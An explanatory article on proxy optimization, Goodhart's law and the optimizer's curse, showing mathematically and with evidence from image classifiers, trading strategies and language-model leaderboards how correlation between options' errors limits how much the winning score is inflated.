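# How correlation between options affects the risk of optimizing a flawed proxy

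## What happens when a search trusts a flawed score

Proxy optimization means choosing among options by a measurable score that stands in for something harder to measure. An employer ranks applicants by a test because it can't observe their job performance in advance. A machine-learning team keeps the version of a model that answers the most questions correctly on a small exam. Such scores contain errors, and searching for the highest score tends to select options whose errors raise their scores. How misleading the highest score is depends on the number of options, how large the errors can get, and whether similar options share their errors.

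The action space is the set of options a search can choose from, such as answers, designs, models or policies. Each option has a true value V, which is how good it is by the standard that matters, and a proxy score U, which the search maximizes instead of V. The proxy error X is the difference between them, so U = V + X. The letters U and V follow *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. An exploit is an option with low true value that scores high because of its error, such as a nonsensical essay of stock phrases that gets top marks from a grading program.

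The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. In the extremal variant, selection moves into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, and in the adversarial variant, other agents with their own goals break it. The regressional variant is the simplest, and it affects every inexact measure.

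### How much error the winner carries

Suppose N options have true values drawn independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and variance Var V. Each option's score is its true value plus an error with mean zero and variance Var X. The error is independent of the option's true value and of every other option. Each score is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over the possible errors equals the true value. The standard deviation of the scores is σ_U = √(Var V + Var X).

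If F(y) is the chance that one draw falls below y, the chance that all N independent draws fall below y is F(y)^N. Grossmann (2022) uses this in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* to calculate that the highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is on average 3.241 standard deviations above the mean. For ten draws, the table *Expected values of normal order statistics* gives 1.539. If m_N is this average for N draws, the highest score in the search averages σ_U × m_N.

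For large N, m_N grows very slowly, like √(2 ln N). Going from ten options to a thousand only about doubles it. The square-root formula gets the growth rate right but overestimates m_N at any ordinary N. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) show that the formula gives 2.80 at fifty draws, where the true value is 2.25, and 6.44 at a billion draws, where the true value is 6.09. They recommend against using it as an approximation unless N is "fantastically large".

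The remaining step is to divide the winning score between value and error. When V and X are independent Gaussians, an option with score u has an expected error of

u × Var X / (Var X + Var V).

The fraction of the winner's score that is error does not depend on N. If both variances equal 1, σ_U is 1.41 and the fraction is one half. The best of ten then scores 2.18 on average, of which 1.09 is error. The best of 1,000 scores 4.58, of which 2.29 is error. If the error variance is 4 instead, the best of 1,000 scores 7.25, of which 5.80 is error.

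Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, gave the effect its name in decision analysis. They showed that someone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, and that the selection alone causes it. A close relative in auction theory is the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, relate the optimizer's curse to overfitting, the tendency of a model to perform better on the data used to fit it than on new data.

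The formula was reasonably accurate in experiments with language models. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, producing four candidates at a time. They scored the candidates on a small set of questions, then tested all of them on 600 others. For each winner, they calculated the ratio of its real lead over the batch average to its measured lead. The Gaussian model predicted this ratio with a mean absolute error of 0.064 across nine settings, and tended to overestimate it where true effects had heavy tails. When candidates were scored on 16 questions, the real lead was between 1 and 51 percent of the measured one. The simple model does not cover full runs that reused the same questions for many rounds. In those runs, the final score exceeded accuracy on the other questions by 13 to 20 percentage points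 with 16 scoring questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

### Four meanings of risk

People who call proxy optimization risky may have any of four quantities in mind, and these need not rise together.

Optimism is the amount by which the winner's score overstates its true value. It matters to anyone who budgets based on that score, and it can be large even when no other option would have been better. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects a gain that does not exist.

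Regret is the true value of the best available option minus that of the selected one. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their earlier paper recomputes how disappointment changes as the true values of the options move apart. At a spacing of 1 between neighbouring options, the expected disappointment is still 0.54 (the original paper printed 0.22), although the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At a spacing of 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that disappointment, or optimism, equals regret plus the amount by which the winning score exceeds the true value of the best option. The distinction between optimism and regret matters in practice because different methods reduce each one. In the paper's simulations of marketing experiments, when two treatments are nearly alike, estimating the winner's value on separate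 data removes optimism best, but trusting the raw ranking does best at keeping regret low.

A stricter meaning of risk is that the search leaves its user with a lower true value than the starting point, which is worse than not searching. The starting point here is an option picked at random, whose expected true value is zero. Finally, risk can mean the probability of selecting an exploit. This probability can matter more than any average when a single bad choice is intolerable, as with a drug or a bridge.

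The Gaussian model has no separate class of exploits, but the chance that the winner is worse than an average option (V < 0) plays a similar role. With equal variances, the chance that V is negative given a score z standard deviations above the mean is the normal tail probability beyond z. Averaged over the highest of N scores, this chance is exactly 1/(N + 1).

| Options searched | Highest score | Optimism | True value of winner | Regret | Chance that V < 0 |
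|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.45 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.95 | 0.1% |

All figures assume Var V = Var X = 1. A longer search gives its user a better option on average and a much smaller chance of a bad one, even though it looks worse when measured by optimism and regret, which both grow with the search.

### When more search does harm

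Picking the highest-scoring option raises true value on average even when the scores are very poor. If the error variance is 100 times the variance of true value, the highest score among 1,000 options is about 32.6. Only 0.32 of that is true value, but this is still better than a random pick. In the independent Gaussian model, a longer search is never harmful on average, although the top score greatly overstates the option's true value. Any average harm must come from something the model leaves out.

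The outcome may depend on the shape of the error distribution. Gaussian errors are light-tailed, which means that extreme values become rare very fast. If errors are heavy-tailed, huge ones stay comparatively common. An extreme score is then increasingly likely to be nearly all error as the search goes on, and the true value of the chosen option can fall back toward the average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved results of this kind for language models trained on a learned reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful.

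If the error X and the true value V are independent, selecting options with a high score X + V cannot make the expected true value lower than that of a random choice, even if the distributions have heavy tails. For any fixed error x, a score above a threshold t means a true value above t − x. Keeping only options above that cutoff can raise the average of V but never lower it. Since this holds for every x, it also holds when averaging over all errors.

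Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the Gaussian case with dependence. Let c be the covariance of V and X, a measure that is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Among options with a very high score u, the expected true value is about

u × (Var V + c) / (Var V + Var X + 2c).

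As long as true value varies more than error, this stays positive for every possible c, and the goal keeps rising with the proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, because the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options fades to zero while the goal still improves. The sign turns negative only when c is below −Var V, which requires errors that vary more than the true value. With Var V = 1, Var X = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers expected true value by a quarter point, and the best-scoring of 1,000 options has an expected true value of −1.15. The numerator is also the covariance of U and V, so in the Gaussian case search does harm only if the proxy is already negatively correlated with true value among ordinary options, which a user could have noticed before searching.

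Outside the Gaussian case, that warning sign can disappear. Arbital describes ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with errors of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, and across the ten actions the score correlates positively with true value, at about 0.2. Yet the highest score belongs to one of the bad five roughly nine times in ten, and the expected true value of the winner is about −$17, against −$5 for a random pick. The bad actions usually win because their errors vary more, which makes very high scores more likely. Something similar seems likely wherever an evaluator understands the bad options least.

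Optimizing an accurate model can fail in the same way. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a stylized case with one adjustable treatment, such as a dose between 0 and 1. The prediction model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the data come from random assignment, and the analyst keeps separate data for evaluation. Yet the dose with the highest predicted outcome achieves nothing. The model's errors occur where data are sparse, so they barely lower its average accuracy, but optimization selects a dose in that region.

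That dose is an exploit, and exploits reverse the pattern in the last column of the table above. Suppose one option in 10,000 has an error so large that it outscores every option without such an error. A search over ten independent draws has a 0.1 percent chance of including one of these options, so a small trial of the proxy would almost certainly look fine. The chance rises to 9.5 percent over 1,000 draws and to more than 99 percent over 50,000.

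### Correlation with the truth and correlation between options

These results depend on two different correlations. The first is between the proxy U and the true value V at the same option, and it measures how closely high scores go with high quality. In the Gaussian model with equal variances, it is 0.71. Its square, one half, is the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality, which Arbuzov (2026) calls reliability in *Decision System Engineering*.

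The correlation between options describes whether the errors X at two different options go together, so that when one design's score is too high, another's tends to be too high as well. A judge who gives every entry ten points too many makes perfectly correlated errors in this sense, and the best entry still wins. Arbuzov makes the same point about leaderboards, where a bias that raises every model's score equally cannot change which model comes first.

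The correlation between score and true value at a given option does not determine the regret or the optimism. The 1,000 options could share a single error, drawn afresh for each contest, instead of having independent errors. With Var V = Var X = 1 as before, the correlation at any given option over many contests would still be 0.71. But the regret would drop from 0.95 to zero because the ranking would be exactly right, and the average optimism would drop from 2.29 to zero because the shared error is as often negative as positive.

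Real scores usually fall between the extremes. Hu and Tang split the error in each rewritten instruction's score into two parts. All candidates in a batch share the first part, because they face the same questions and the same rival. The second part is specific to each candidate, and only this part of the error helps one candidate beat another. It made up 44 to 60 percent of the error variance in their runs.

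In many action spaces, how much of their error two options share depends on how similar they are. For example, a family looking for the warmest beach on a long coast might use a map that estimates tomorrow's temperature at every point from a few weather stations. If the map is two degrees too warm for one beach, it is probably about two degrees too warm for the next beach too, because both estimates rely on the same station and leave out the same sea breeze. The error at a beach a hundred kilometres away is unrelated.

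A covariance function describes such a pattern by giving the covariance of two errors as a function of the distance d between the options. A common choice is

Cov = Var X × exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the correlation length, the distance over which errors stay similar. If ℓ is 20 kilometres, errors at beaches 2 kilometres apart have a correlation of 0.995. At 20 kilometres it is 0.61, and at 60 kilometres 0.01. An error that changes little between neighbouring options is smooth, and one that changes a lot is rugged. Distance need not be geographical: two designs may differ in a few measurements, or two answers in a few words.

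True value has its own covariance function. The actual temperature may change sharply at a headland where the map's error does not, or barely change where the map switches stations. If the map lists a beach every hundred metres along 100 kilometres of coast, the family has 1,000 forecasts to choose from, but the errors fall into only a handful of separate stretches. For lucky errors, the effective number of options is therefore much closer to ten than to a thousand.

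## How correlation between options limits the largest error

On the coast, how much error two forecasts share depends on the distance between the beaches. In a simpler case, every pair of options has the same correlation, and an exact calculation shows which part of the error a search can exploit.

### Equal correlation

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two options, with ρ between 0 and 1. To keep the formulas short, take the errors to be Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each error is then the sum of two independent parts. All options share one standard normal variable S, and each option i also has a standard normal variable P_i of its own:

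X_i = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × P_i.

The variance of X_i is ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1. The errors of two options share only S, so their covariance is ρ, as required. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so every set of Gaussian errors with equal, non-negative correlations behaves exactly like this one.

In a single contest, S adds the same amount to every score. It can't change the ranking, and the option with the largest error is simply the one with the largest private part:

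largest X_i = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × largest P_i.

Over many contests S averages zero, and the largest of N independent private parts averages m_N. The expected largest error is therefore

√(1 − ρ) × m_N.

With 1,000 options and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.707 × 3.24 = 2.29 standard deviations, compared with 3.24 for independent errors.

Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to obtain the moments of equally correlated normal variables, ranked by size, from those of independent ones. They also covered negative correlations, which increase the expected largest error. But N errors can't all move in opposite directions, so their common correlation can't fall below −1/(N − 1). For 1,000 options, a correlation at that limit raises the expected largest error by only 0.05 percent, so independence is almost the worst case under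 equal correlation. Other kinds of dependence can push the largest error a little higher, up to a known limit.

Because of the square root, moderate correlation has a modest effect. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the expected largest error by 29 percent, and a correlation of 0.75 halves it. With independent options, halving it would require cutting the search from 1,000 options to about 12. In Hu and Tang's batches of rewritten instructions, the private part made up 44 to 60 percent of the error variance. By this formula, the largest error there should be 23 to 34 percent smaller than with independent errors of the same variance.

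The shared part of the error still matters to anyone who relies on the winning score itself. It averages zero over many contests, but in any single contest it can be large in either direction. Correlation makes the winner's score less inflated on average but also less predictable. With 1,000 options, the standard deviation of the largest error is about 0.35 if the errors are independent and 0.75 if ρ = 0.5.

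A search picks the option with the highest score, which may not be the one with the largest error. Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, analyzed this case for studies that measure thousands of genes and follow up on the largest effects. They proved that, for any fixed true values, equally correlated errors produce exactly as much optimism as independent errors with variance 1 − ρ. If all the true values are equal, the correlation multiplies optimism by √(1 − ρ).

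Expected disappointment can shrink much faster if the options' true values differ. In Smith and Winkler's example of three options one unit apart, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 lead to an expected disappointment of 0.54. Suppose instead that the errors share eight ninths of their variance. The private part of each error then has a standard deviation of one third, so neighbouring options are three private standard deviations apart. For that spacing, Smith and Winkler report an expected disappointment of 0.07, or about 0.02 in the original units. The analyst also picks the best option 98 percent of the time instead of 73 percent.

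### Unequal correlations

Real errors rarely have equal correlations. Two theorems make it possible to bound the largest of them anyway, by comparison with errors that do.

Slepian's lemma, from 1962, compares two sets of jointly Gaussian errors, A and B. All errors have mean zero, and each error in A has the same variance as its counterpart in B. If every pair in A is at least as correlated as the same pair in B, the largest error in A is no more likely than the largest in B to exceed any given level. With 1,000 options, the chance that any error exceeds four standard deviations is 3.1 percent if the errors are independent and 1.2 percent if ρ = 0.5.

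The Sudakov–Fernique inequality drops the condition on variances. *Moment Inequalities for Suprema of Gaussian Random Processes* (Diaconu, 2025) states both theorems in terms of the mean squared difference between two errors, E(X_i − X_j)². If this difference is no larger in A than in B for every pair, the expected largest error is no larger in A. This conclusion is weaker than Slepian's because it covers only the average largest error, not the chance that the largest error exceeds a particular level. For errors with variance 1, the mean squared difference is 2(1 − ρ_ij), where ρ_ij is the correlation of the pair, so a higher correlation means a smaller difference. The lecture notes *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field* (2017) treat the square root of the mean squared difference as a distance between options. Errors that are further apart have a larger expected maximum.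 Covering numbers, a standard tool for continuous spaces, use the same distance.

Chatterjee (2008), in *An error bound in the Sudakov-Fernique inequality*, gives a short proof. The maximum has sharp corners, so Chatterjee first replaces it with a smooth function,

(1/β) × ln(e^(βx_1) + … + e^(βx_N)),

which approaches the maximum as β grows. The next step turns set A gradually into set B by mixing the two in changing proportions. At each moment, the expected smooth maximum changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum over all pairs of options. Each term is the amount by which that pair's squared difference is larger in B than in A, and no weight is negative. If no pair is closer together in B than in A, the expected maximum can't fall along the way.

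The proof also works when the means are not zero, as long as they are the same in both sets. The inequality therefore covers whole scores, whose means are the options' true values. More correlated errors can't raise the expected top score, whether or not the options are equally good.

The theorems can bound the expected largest error even when the correlations are known only roughly. Suppose that 1,000 errors each have variance 1 and that the correlations between them all lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected largest error would be 1.78 if every correlation were 0.7 and 2.71 if every correlation were 0.3, so its actual value must lie between those two numbers.

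Both theorems can fail when errors are not Gaussian, because a few rare events may then determine the correlation. Consider two options. In 1 percent of contests both errors are +10, and in another 1 percent both are −10. In the other 98 percent, one error, chosen at random, is +1 and the other is −1. The correlation is 0.34, and it is positive only because of the rare large errors, since the ordinary errors always have opposite signs. The larger of the two errors averages 0.98. It would average only 0.68 if the errors were independent with the same individual distributions, so positive correlation makes the largest error worse in this example.

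According to *Stochastic Orderings of Multivariate Elliptical Distributions* (2019), Das Gupta and colleagues generalized Slepian's lemma in 1972 to elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipsoids like those of a Gaussian. Some of these distributions are heavy-tailed, but uncorrelated errors that follow them are usually not independent, so the generalized lemma doesn't compare correlated heavy-tailed errors with independent ones.

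A condition called association does allow that comparison. *A note about Domination and monotonicity in disordered systems* (2016) defines errors as associated if any two quantities that never decrease when an error increases have a non-negative covariance. The chance that all the errors stay below a given level is then at least as high as for independent errors with the same individual distributions, so the largest error tends to be smaller. Association is a much stronger condition than positive correlation, and the two options above don't satisfy it.

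### Groups of near-copies

Many action spaces consist of groups of similar options, such as ten essay drafts with a hundred small variants each. If the variants in each group all have the same error and the groups are independent, there are only m different errors among m groups, however many variants each group has.

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) simulated a search through 500 trading strategies that had no ability to predict returns. The search kept the strategy whose test statistic was largest in absolute value. That value averaged 3.26 when the 500 strategies were independent, 2.78 when they formed 100 groups of copies, 1.90 when they formed ten groups, and 0.77 when all 500 were identical. Predictions from extreme value theory that used roughly the number of groups in place of 500 came within 4 percent of these averages.

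The expected largest error is slightly higher among near-copies than among exact copies. Consider an example with ten groups of 100 options, where errors have a correlation of 0.99 within each group and none between groups. The part of each error that isn't shared within the group has a standard deviation of only 0.1, but the largest of 100 such parts averages 0.25. The expected largest error over all 1,000 options is about 1.78, which is what about 17 independent options would give. For ten groups of exact copies, it is 1.54.

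### Three ways to count effective options

The effective number of options is the smaller number of independent options that would give the same result as N correlated ones. Researchers define this number in several ways, and the values can differ enormously because each definition matches a different result.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish needed to know how precise an average is. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing five of them is less informative than interviewing five strangers. In the equal-correlation model, the average of N errors has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/N. The average of n independent errors has variance 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

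n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The denominator is Kish's design effect. As N grows, the count approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, because averaging never removes the shared part. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply this count to repeated answers from a language model and stress that the ceiling applies to estimation, not selection.

The participation ratio matches the overall pattern of correlation. Let Σ be the correlation matrix, the N × N table of all pairwise correlations, and let ‖Σ‖² be the sum of its squared entries. The ratio is

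N² / ‖Σ‖².

This ratio equals N for uncorrelated options, 1 for perfectly correlated ones, and m for m equally large groups of exact copies. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, describes measures of this type as the number of uncorrelated dimensions that would produce the same overall pattern of covariation. Under equal correlation, the ratio becomes N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ²), which is Kish's formula with ρ² in place of ρ, so it never exceeds 1/ρ².

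The third count matches the expected largest error. It is the number n for which m_n = √(1 − ρ) × m_N. For very large N, m_N grows like √(2 ln N), and

√(1 − ρ) × √(2 ln N) = √(2 ln N^(1−ρ)).

To leading order, N equally correlated options therefore behave like N^(1−ρ) independent ones. This count has no ceiling.

For 1,000 options with ρ = 0.5, the leading-order formula gives about 32. A more exact answer requires a table of expected maxima. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists 2.286 for 55 draws and 2.293 for 56, so the target of 2.292 corresponds to about 56 draws. The formula's answer is too low because √(2 ln N) overestimates m_N more at small N than at large N.

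For larger searches, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) closely approximates m_n as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for n up to 100 million. The last column of the table uses this approximation for the exact count.

| Result that the count matches | Count for N = 1,000 | Largest error this count implies | Count for N = 1,000,000 |
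|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of an average (Kish) | 2 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Overall correlation (participation ratio) | 4 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Expected largest error, leading order | 32 | 2.07 | 1,000 |
| Expected largest error, exact | 56 | 2.29 | about 2,000 |

All figures assume ρ = 0.5.

The two small counts mostly reflect the shared part of the error, because averaging keeps all of it and cancels nearly all of the private parts. In a ranking, the shared part cancels, so the private parts determine which option comes first. The participation ratio is low for a similar reason. It is calculated from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which are the variances along its independent directions. In the example, the direction corresponding to the shared part has a variance of 500.5, and the other 999 have a variance of 0.5 each. The participation ratio squares these variances, so the largest one dominates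 even though the other 999 together make up about half of the total variance.

For questions about selection, the count should be based on the largest error. An analyst who used the participation ratio would expect the luckiest of 1,000 worthless options to score about 1.03. It would actually score 2.29 on average, and the analyst might mistake the difference for real quality. The small counts might also lead the analyst to conclude that adding options adds no risk, because they stay at 2 and 4 when the number of options grows from 1,000 to a million. The expected largest error, however, rises from 2.29 to 3.44.

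The reverse mistake, treating the 1,000 errors as 56 independent ones when computing an average, is just as serious. It gives a standard error of 0.13 instead of the correct 0.71.

In Nikolopoulos's simulations, the participation ratio worked well for groups of exact copies but failed for a single group of 500 strategies with a correlation of 0.6. The ratio for that group was 2.8, which gave a predicted winning statistic of 1.34, but the simulated average was 2.56. Part of the gap arises because the search considered absolute values. The shared part then no longer cancels, since it pushes every statistic away from zero in the same direction, and this adds about 0.62 to the winner. The private parts contribute √0.4 × 3.04 = 1.92, which by itself exceeds the prediction. The total is 2.54, close to the simulated value. Nikolopoulos states that the ratio does not determine extremes for every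 correlation matrix and derives the method for searches made up of many highly correlated groups.

### The effective number of tests in genetics

Geneticists were early to use effective numbers when searching for the largest of many statistics. A study may test a million DNA variants for a link to a disease. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so their tests are correlated, and a significance threshold designed for a million independent tests is too strict.

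Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, review four formulas that estimate an effective number of tests from eigenvalues. The formulas largely agree when tests are uncorrelated or perfectly correlated, but differ in between. For 1,000 tests with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the Cheverud–Nyholt formula gives 750 and the Li–Ji formula gives 501.

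These numbers differ greatly from 2, 4 and 56 because geneticists want to match another result, the chance that at least one test passes a strict threshold by luck. In the running example, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 errors exceeds four standard deviations is 1.2 percent, the same as for about 380 independent errors. As the threshold rises further, the matching number approaches 1,000, because Gaussian errors with a correlation below 1 rarely reach extreme levels together. In some other distributions, extreme errors do occur together, and the extremal index measures how strongly they cluster.

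Using a count of 56 would therefore understate the risk of an exploit that needs an error of at least four standard deviations. It would put the chance at 0.2 percent, about a seventh of the true figure. Moderate correlation protects much less against rare, very large errors than against ordinary overestimates.

None of the genetic formulas is exact. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* compared several with simulations and found particularly good agreement for two, including Li–Ji. If the correlation matrix is known, simulation can replace the count. Cinar and Viechtbauer describe drawing many sets of normal variables with those correlations and calculating the statistic of interest for each set. Tan and colleagues instead resample the original data, which preserves the correlations without modeling them. They point out that accounting for correlation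 helps most when the correlation is intermediate. Near zero, methods that assume independence work well, and near 1 there is almost no optimism left to correct.

### Correlation between true values lowers the gain

Options that share their errors often share much of their true value too. Two drafts that differ in one sentence are about equally good, and a grader will misjudge them in about the same way. Having fewer effective options then reduces both how much the search can gain and how wrong the score can be.

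Suppose that any two true values have correlation ρ_V and any two errors have correlation ρ_X, with true values and errors independent of each other. Only the private parts affect the ranking. Their variances are

a = (1 − ρ_V) × Var V and b = (1 − ρ_X) × Var X.

The winner's private score averages √(a + b) × m_N. As in the fully independent case, the winning score divides in proportion to the variances, so a fraction a/(a + b) of it is true value and the rest is optimism. For 1,000 options with Var V = Var X = 1, this gives:

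| Correlation of errors | Correlation of true values | Optimism | True value of winner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.32 | 2.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.67 |

If only the errors are correlated, all three results improve. If the true values are as correlated as the errors, optimism is still lower than in the independent case, but the winner's true value is lower too. Regret also falls, partly because the best available option is closer to the average.

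If 1,000 options consist of ten groups of exact copies, with the same true value and the same error within each group, the search does no better than one over ten independent options. The winner's average true value is less than half what it would be with 1,000 independent options, and the winner is about 90 times as likely to be worse than an average option. However, the search is less likely to find a rare exploit, because it has only ten chances instead of 1,000.

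## Evidence from choosing among similar models and trading strategies

Machine-learning researchers usually compare models by accuracy on a test set, a fixed collection of questions or images with known answers. Test accuracy is a proxy for accuracy on all the examples the models might be given. The error in this proxy comes from chance, because some test sets contain more of the examples that a given model gets right. Two models that make the same mistakes have the same error in their test accuracy, so researchers can measure the correlation between these errors directly by comparing the models' mistakes.

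### Why heavily used test sets still work

For almost a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on the same 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If researchers choose N models without looking at the n test images, the largest error in any model's score is on the order of √(ln N / n). If they use earlier test results to build new models, the largest error can grow to the order of √(N/n) in the worst case. For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, these formulas give about 1 and 14 percentage points. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images in 2019 and found little or no such overfitting, and models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones.

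Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, proposed that the models are too similar for the worst case to occur. Among 66 ImageNet models, any two were both right or both wrong on an average of 85 percent of images. Models with the same accuracies that made their mistakes independently would agree on only 62 percent.

Agreement can be converted into correlation. Two models with error rate p whose mistakes have correlation ρ disagree on a share

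2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

of the images. At the average error rate of 24.4 percent, 85 percent agreement implies a correlation of about 0.59. Under equal correlation, this makes the expected largest error 36 percent smaller than it would be for independent models. Mania and colleagues also examined models from an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. Those models agreed on 97.5 percent of images, which looks like much greater similarity. However, they were 96.8 percent accurate, so independent mistakes would already produce 94 percent agreement. The implied correlation is again about 0.6.

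The usual guarantee for a reused test set is the union bound, under which the chance that at least one model's score is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the chances for each model. With 50,000 images, the bound guarantees with 95 percent probability that 257,397 models all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. For similar models, the sum counts the same sampling error many times.

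The refined bound starts with the chance that one reference model's score is too high by at least ε − t, which is slightly less than ε. For every other model, it adds only the chance that the model's score is too high by at least ε while the reference model's score is not too high by even ε − t. These additions are small because two models that usually agree rarely have scores that are off by such different amounts. With 85 percent agreement between every pair, the refined bound covers about four times as many models, or roughly a million.

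A more general theorem uses several reference models. A similarity cover at level η is a set of references chosen so that every model under test has two close matches, one at least as accurate as itself and one at most as accurate. Each match must agree with it on at least a share η of examples. If the smallest such set has N_η members, the chance that any of the N scores is off by ε or more is at most

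2N_η × exp(−nε²/2) + 2N × exp(−(nε/4) × ln(1 + ε / (4(1 − η)))).

The first term depends on the number of references, so N_η acts as an effective number of options. The second term still contains the full N but shrinks quickly as η approaches 1.

The fourfold gain probably understates how much similarity helps, because the calculation uses only pairwise agreement. Mania and colleagues also considered a simple model in which every classifier gets the easy images right and makes independent mistakes on the rest. In that case, the same test set could support about 100 million models. This is another form of the equal-correlation model, where the shared part of the error is the number of hard images in the test set. The independence assumption isn't exactly true, since all 66 models misclassified the same 4.7 percent of the images, but overlapping mistakes on hard images make the models even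 more similar.

### Leaderboards for language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

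Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the top score on each of 14 language-model benchmarks overstates the winning model's performance. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from each benchmark and ranked the models again on each set. All the models were scored on the same tasks in each draw, so the method preserves any correlation between their results. The estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. To check the estimates, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and measured the winner's score on the other half. Correcting for the estimated overstatement reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

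On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2 percent, which was estimated to be 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues placed 13 of the 173 models in a leading tier whose members the test could not separate. If those 13 were equally good and succeeded or failed independently, the highest score among them would be about 3 points too high on average. The 0.9-point estimate is lower partly because the 13 models may differ in ability and partly because they all face the same tasks.

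A company may also test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this with up to 50 private versions and showed that a weaker model family can overtake a stronger one. Yang and Chen (2026) studied the effect of choosing among similar versions in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* Their example uses 27 versions, the number of Llama 4 variants Meta reportedly tested before one release. The lead over a rival that the best version needs for statistical significance is the same as if the company had picked the best of 5 to 19 independent versions, depending on how correlated the 27 are.

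Yang and Chen also found that the most obvious way to measure this correlation, pooling all the questions, can be badly wrong. They trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on two benchmarks, MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 questions). Across all the questions, the versions' results had a correlation of about 0.9. But the versions were ranked by the plain average of their two benchmark scores, and the errors in that average had a correlation of only 0.46. GSM8K produced 91 percent of the variance in the average, because a score based on fewer questions is noisier, and the versions were much less alike on it. Using 0.9 in the equal-correlation formula would underestimate the expected largest error by more than half.

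The answer also depends on what is treated as random. When Yang and Chen treated the subjects covered by MMLU as the random draw, instead of individual questions, the correlation of the ranked score rose to 0.92. They also audited 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 were too small to be significant given the sampling error of a single comparison, even assuming no hidden search.

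Selection can also inflate every competitor's score by a similar amount. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks. For each of eight architectures per benchmark, they tried 30 random settings of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. They chose the best setting using either separate validation data, as textbooks recommend, or the test set itself.

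Choosing on the test set raised average accuracy by 0.08 to 2.81 percentage points, depending on the architecture and benchmark. When every architecture had this advantage, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of neighbours swapped places on each of the other two. When only one architecture at a time had it, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival. Optimism common to all competitors acts like a shared error. The experiment covered only random search with a small budget, and a search that learns from earlier test results could exploit the test set more.

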